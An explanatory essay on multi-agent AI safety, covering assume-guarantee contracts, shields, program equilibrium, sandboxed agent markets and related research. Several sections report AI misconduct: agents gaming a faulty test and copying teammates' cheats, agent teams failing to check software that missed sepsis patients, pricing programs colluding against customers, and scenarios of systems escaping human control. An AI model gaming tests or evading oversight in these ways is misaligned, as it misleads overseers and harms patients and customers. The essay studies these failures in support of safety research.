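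Assume-guarantee reasoning catches such conflicts by writing the assumption into the statement that the developer proves. The usual notation is

$$\langle A \rangle\; M\; \langle G \rangle$$

which *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines as follows: whenever component $M$ is part of a system that satisfies the assumption $A$, that system also satisfies the guarantee $G$. To combine two such statements, a verifier checks that each component's guarantee implies the other's assumption. Here the check fails, because a depot that draws at most 60 may draw more than 40. If each controller keeps to 50 and each proof assumes at most 50 from the rest of the line, the check succeeds and the total never exceeds 100. Limits of 60 and 40 would also work, provided the developers agreed on who gets which. A third depot would invalidate either arrangement.

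Combining components can also narrow the conditions under which they work. In an example from *Pacti* (2023), which presents a software tool for these calculations, one component accepts inputs up to 2 and never outputs more than it receives. Its output goes to a second component that accepts inputs only up to 1, so the chain is guaranteed to work only for inputs up to 1.

Guarantees that depend on each other need extra care. Suppose each depot is guaranteed to keep to 50 if the other does. Both guarantees hold on a night when both depots draw 80, because neither condition is met, so together they don't prove that either depot keeps to 50. The guarantees become useful when each depends only on the other depot's earlier behavior. If both depots start below 50, and each keeps to 50 in any second provided the other has done so up to the second before, then by induction neither ever exceeds 50.

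Choosing limits can be harder than checking them. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) describes a way to search for them in networks of controllers that disturb one another weakly. To see why weak disturbance matters, suppose each controller can hold its voltage error to 1 volt plus 80% of its neighbour's error. A shared limit $L$ must then satisfy $L \ge 1 + 0.8L$, so the smallest limit is 5 volts. If the share were 100%, no limit would work, even though each controller holds its error to 1 volt when it runs alone.

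Limits that ignore what the neighbour is doing can also waste capacity. Suppose each depot can charge slowly at 30 kilowatts or fast at 70. The 100-kilowatt line can carry one depot at each speed, but a controller that must be safe whatever its neighbour does can never charge fast, so the two depots together use at most 60 kilowatts.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves problems of this form by giving each system a standing obligation. For example, if the second depot must always charge slowly, the first may charge fast. The method checks all the obligations together, so each system can safely rely on the others to meet theirs. Each system then gets a shield that blocks actions the certified obligations don't allow, and a learning algorithm picks the certified set of obligations that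 earns the team the most reward. Because the systems share one reward, the method doesn't have to handle a case where the second depot's owner objects to charging slowly.

Abilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination, even when they belong to different AI agents. For instance, an agent that can only read a company's payroll could pass it to another that can only send messages, and the second agent could then leak it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with three capabilities, the third of which requires both of the others. If every capability required only one other, the problem couldn't arise, because an agent with the first capability in a chain could reach the last one by itself.

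The paper concludes that validating components individually and then combining them can't formally guarantee safety, however carefully people design the components. This is true if the validation covers only what each agent can do alone, but it is too strong as a general claim. If somebody proves that the first agent never passes payroll data to anyone, and the second has no other way to get it, the pair can't leak it.

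### Two loyal systems and a worse result

Systems that each meet their own guarantees can still produce a bad outcome together, even when every assumption holds. Suppose two factories share a lake, and each has an AI system that decides whether to treat its waste. Treating the waste costs a factory 1 unit, and dumping it untreated costs the other factory 2.

| | B treats its waste | B dumps it |
|---|---|---|
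| A treats its waste | A bears 1, B bears 1 | A bears 3, B bears 0 |
| A dumps it | A bears 0, B bears 3 | A bears 2, B bears 2 |

Each system serves its owner perfectly. Whatever B does, A's owner saves 1 if A dumps, and the same is true for B. Both systems therefore dump, and each owner loses 2, although each would have lost only 1 if both systems had treated their waste. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome is an equilibrium because neither owner would gain if only their own system switched to treating its waste.

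An off switch wouldn't help. If each system asked its owner for permission to dump, a rational owner would give it, because refusing would raise that owner's costs by 1. So each system can have a valid proof that it makes the best choice for its owner given what the other does, and both owners still end up worse off than they needed to be. The restaurant-booking systems that Trivedi and colleagues imagine also each do their job well, yet hundreds of people go without dinner.

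### Is aligning one system with one person enough?

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that aligning one AI system with one person isn't enough. They distinguish cases by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved, and observe that most technical research on catastrophic risk had dealt with one person and one system. They expect that situation to be brief. Once someone can delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have a financial reason to sell copies, and competitors will try to reproduce it.

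One of their scenarios resembles the payroll example on a larger scale. Group A releases a powerful system that manages machine-learning projects but lacks a key mental ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and group A's system finds and uses it. People can no longer stop the resulting system, and neither group planned for this outcome.

Critch and Krueger offer a hopeful and a gloomy precedent for how people would cope. Governments agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. But the trading programs of competing firms contributed to the "flash crash" in the financial markets in May 2010. Critch and Krueger don't predict which precedent the future will follow, so they conclude that researchers should work out technical solutions for many people and many systems before anybody urgently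 needs them.

Defenders of work on one-to-one alignment can reasonably reply that a system that truly served its owner would notice that both factories were losing money, propose a deal, and help monitor the lake. Similarly, if competition between AI companies were about to cause a catastrophe, honest AI advisers would warn the governments that could stop it, and these governments are few enough to negotiate. On this view, an adviser that kept its owner happy while a disaster approached would not be aligned.

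The same people argue that looking after human interests needn't be a severe disadvantage in a competitive economy. Suppose a country reinvests 95% of its income and spends the rest on its people, while the world average is 99%. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the country will still have about 69% of its original share after the world economy has grown 10,000-fold.

That reply works if the parties have time to negotiate and a way to enforce the deal. Competition can leave them too little time. A company whose board reviews its AI system's decisions may fall behind one whose board doesn't, so each board may tell its system to stop asking for approval, even if they would all prefer that everyone slow down. Alignment by itself also doesn't provide enforcement. A perfectly loyal system that has promised to treat the waste will still dump it if dumping benefits its owner and nobody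 can punish the breach. The neighbour knows this, so the system's loyalty makes its promise less credible. Aligned systems would probably make good agreements easier to find, but a proof that each is aligned with its owner doesn't establish that they will reach one.

### Pricing programs that learn to cooperate

Sometimes the systems do cooperate, but in a way that harms other people. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs had no way to communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one program undercut the others, the rest lowered their prices for a while and then gradually raised them, which made undercutting unprofitable.

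Each program served its owner well, and the owners as a group did better than they would have under competition. They gained at the expense of customers, and none of the programs acted on the customers' behalf. A proof that a group of systems cooperates is therefore reassuring only if the group's goals include the interests of everyone it affects. These programs were far simpler than today's language models, and the market was simulated, so the result is evidence that such cooperation can happen but not of how common it is.

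### AI teams with one goal

Teams of language models can do worse than a single model even without rival owners. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to one Claude agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model, with a project manager dividing the work among eight programmers. The researchers tested five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

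In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, and the experiment measured which one the agents sacrificed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if it treated nobody else.

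With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The second task was to recommend news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models' teams did 12 to 17 points worse than their single agents. Neither tests of a single agent nor tests of a team on a different task would have predicted how a team would behave.

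In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the figure doesn't prove that they caused the gap. The behaviours also explained much less of the gap on the news task. Still, the pattern resembles a missing guarantee, because every programmer had a module to deliver but nobody was responsible for whether the assembled program protected patients.

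The most reliable remedy filled that gap by having the project manager write safety requirements for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

### Cheating that spreads

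Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents copy each other's misconduct. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

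When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

One sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 single agents cheat without seeing an example. To test whether approval also affected copying, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record cheated. Agents could learn even from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no correct solution could pass.

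Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, it had risen to 30% where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, since some problems may have been easier to cheat on, and nobody cheated on the second problem the networks received.

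Cheating doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often one would appear in ordinary use.

The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same whether an agent worked alone or in a team, but in a team its input included other agents' work. The 7% figure is evidence about the inputs a lone agent receives, so it can't support a guarantee about teams. A universal guarantee would avoid this problem. The verified £100 payment limit holds however strongly other agents urge a model to spend, although ten agents with separate £100 limits could still spend £1,000 between them. The guarantee for Scientist AI doesn't yet extend to several interacting predictors.

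### Contracts that make cooperation pay

The factory owners can escape their dilemma if they can sign a binding contract. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, analyse a game with the same payoffs and add a rule that anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5. A factory that dumps while its neighbour treats now bears 1.5 instead of 0, and the neighbour bears 1.5 instead of 3. If both dump, the payments cancel out and each still bears 2.

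Each factory's total cost is now lower if it treats its waste, whatever the other factory does. Its cost is 1 instead of 1.5 if the other treats its waste, and 1.5 instead of 2 if the other doesn't. Any payment above 1 would have this effect. Both owners would also sign, because the contract lowers each one's cost from 2 to 1.

Christoffersen and colleagues extend the idea to all Markov games in which every agent can observe the full state. In their method, one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on the state and their actions, and the contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. They prove that if the proposing agent can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, the agents achieve the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by being the only one to change its policy, from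 any state the game could reach. This excludes equilibria that depend on threats an agent would have no reason to carry out.

The lake shows how the proof works:

1. Without a contract each factory bears 2, so B won't accept a contract that leaves it bearing more than 2.
2. The lowest possible total cost is 2, which requires both factories to treat their waste. If A proposes the contract and B bears 2, the best result A can hope for is to bear 0.
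3. A can achieve this by adding a signing fee of 1, paid by B. After both treat their waste, A bears 1 − 1 = 0 and B bears 1 + 1 = 2.
4. No acceptable contract is better for A, so A proposes one of this kind, and both factories treat their waste.

The total cost falls from 4 to 2, but A receives the entire benefit. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair in some settings. The total also excludes anyone outside the game. If the players were the firms in Calvano's market, a contract that maximised their total reward could be a price-fixing agreement.

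The transfers may also have to be very large. The general theorem requires the range of contracts to include payments of up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one round and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100 times the largest reward in a round, which a real company might be unable to pay.

Christoffersen and colleagues also trained agents to use contracts. In one simulated game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but only eating apples earns a reward, so selfish agents don't clean. With contracts, an agent that eats apples can give another agent some of its reward for cleaning the river. After a fixed number of training steps in this game and others, the agents' total reward came close to or exceeded that of a single controller trained to maximise it.

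In the theorem, nobody can break a contract because it changes the agents' rewards directly, but in practice somebody has to detect the dumping and collect the payment. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) covers contracts whose limits an AI agent's software provably can't exceed, and it distinguishes compliance from safety. For example, an agent may keep every recorded payment within its budget while the service it uses charges additional fees. Similarly, a contract about recorded discharges could miss a second waste pipe that isn't in the record. The paper therefore recommends that the parties decide which assumptions they will accept without proof and who is responsible if one fails.

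Program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, replaces the outside enforcer with programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each factory owner submits the program "treat the waste if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise dump it". Both factories then treat their waste. If one owner submitted a different program, the other factory would dump, and the owner who switched would bear at least 2 instead of 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

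An extra space in one program would end this cooperation. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Nobody knows how to produce such a proof for a large neural network.

The methods make different demands on the people and systems involved:

| Method | Who must take part | What they must be able to observe | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
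| Fixed limits on the power line | Every system that draws power | Its own load | The verified controllers |
| Obligations certified together | Every member of a team with one shared reward | Enough of the state to apply its shield | The shield on each system |
| Formal contracts | Every agent in the game, and all must accept | The state, and who departed from the agreement | Someone who can transfer rewards |
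| Program equilibrium | Owners who commit to a program in advance | The code that the other owner will really run | The programs themselves, by refusing to cooperate |

### Rules for a market of AI agents

A contract that everyone must accept is hard to imagine for thousands of agents with different owners. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose governing such agents through the rules of the market where they trade. They argue that AI with general human-level abilities might first appear in a network of specialised agents instead of one system. For example, one agent might find company filings, a second extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a fourth assign the work and write the report. Since no agent could produce the report alone, testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring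 for tasks that only groups can solve and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

The proposed market would operate in a sandbox, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check their code, payments and messages before these affected the outside world. The market would also track each agent's reputation and keep records for auditors. These rules form the first of four layers of protection. The others are the safety of each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation.

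Tomašev and colleagues expect this arrangement to be robust if the layers mostly fail for different reasons, but they don't prove that it is safe. If each of four layers missed 10% of dangerous actions, and the failures were independent, only one dangerous action in 10,000 would get past all four. But if a shared weakness defeated all four layers 1% of the time, at least one in 100 would get through. Agents built on the same model, including those that monitor the others, could easily share a weakness.

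Like ARIA's gatekeeper, the sandbox protects people only from agents that stay inside it. Human checks take time, so an owner who runs an agent outside the market could act faster than competitors inside it. Unless someone can detect and penalise this, owners have much the same reason to leave the market as factories have to dump their waste.
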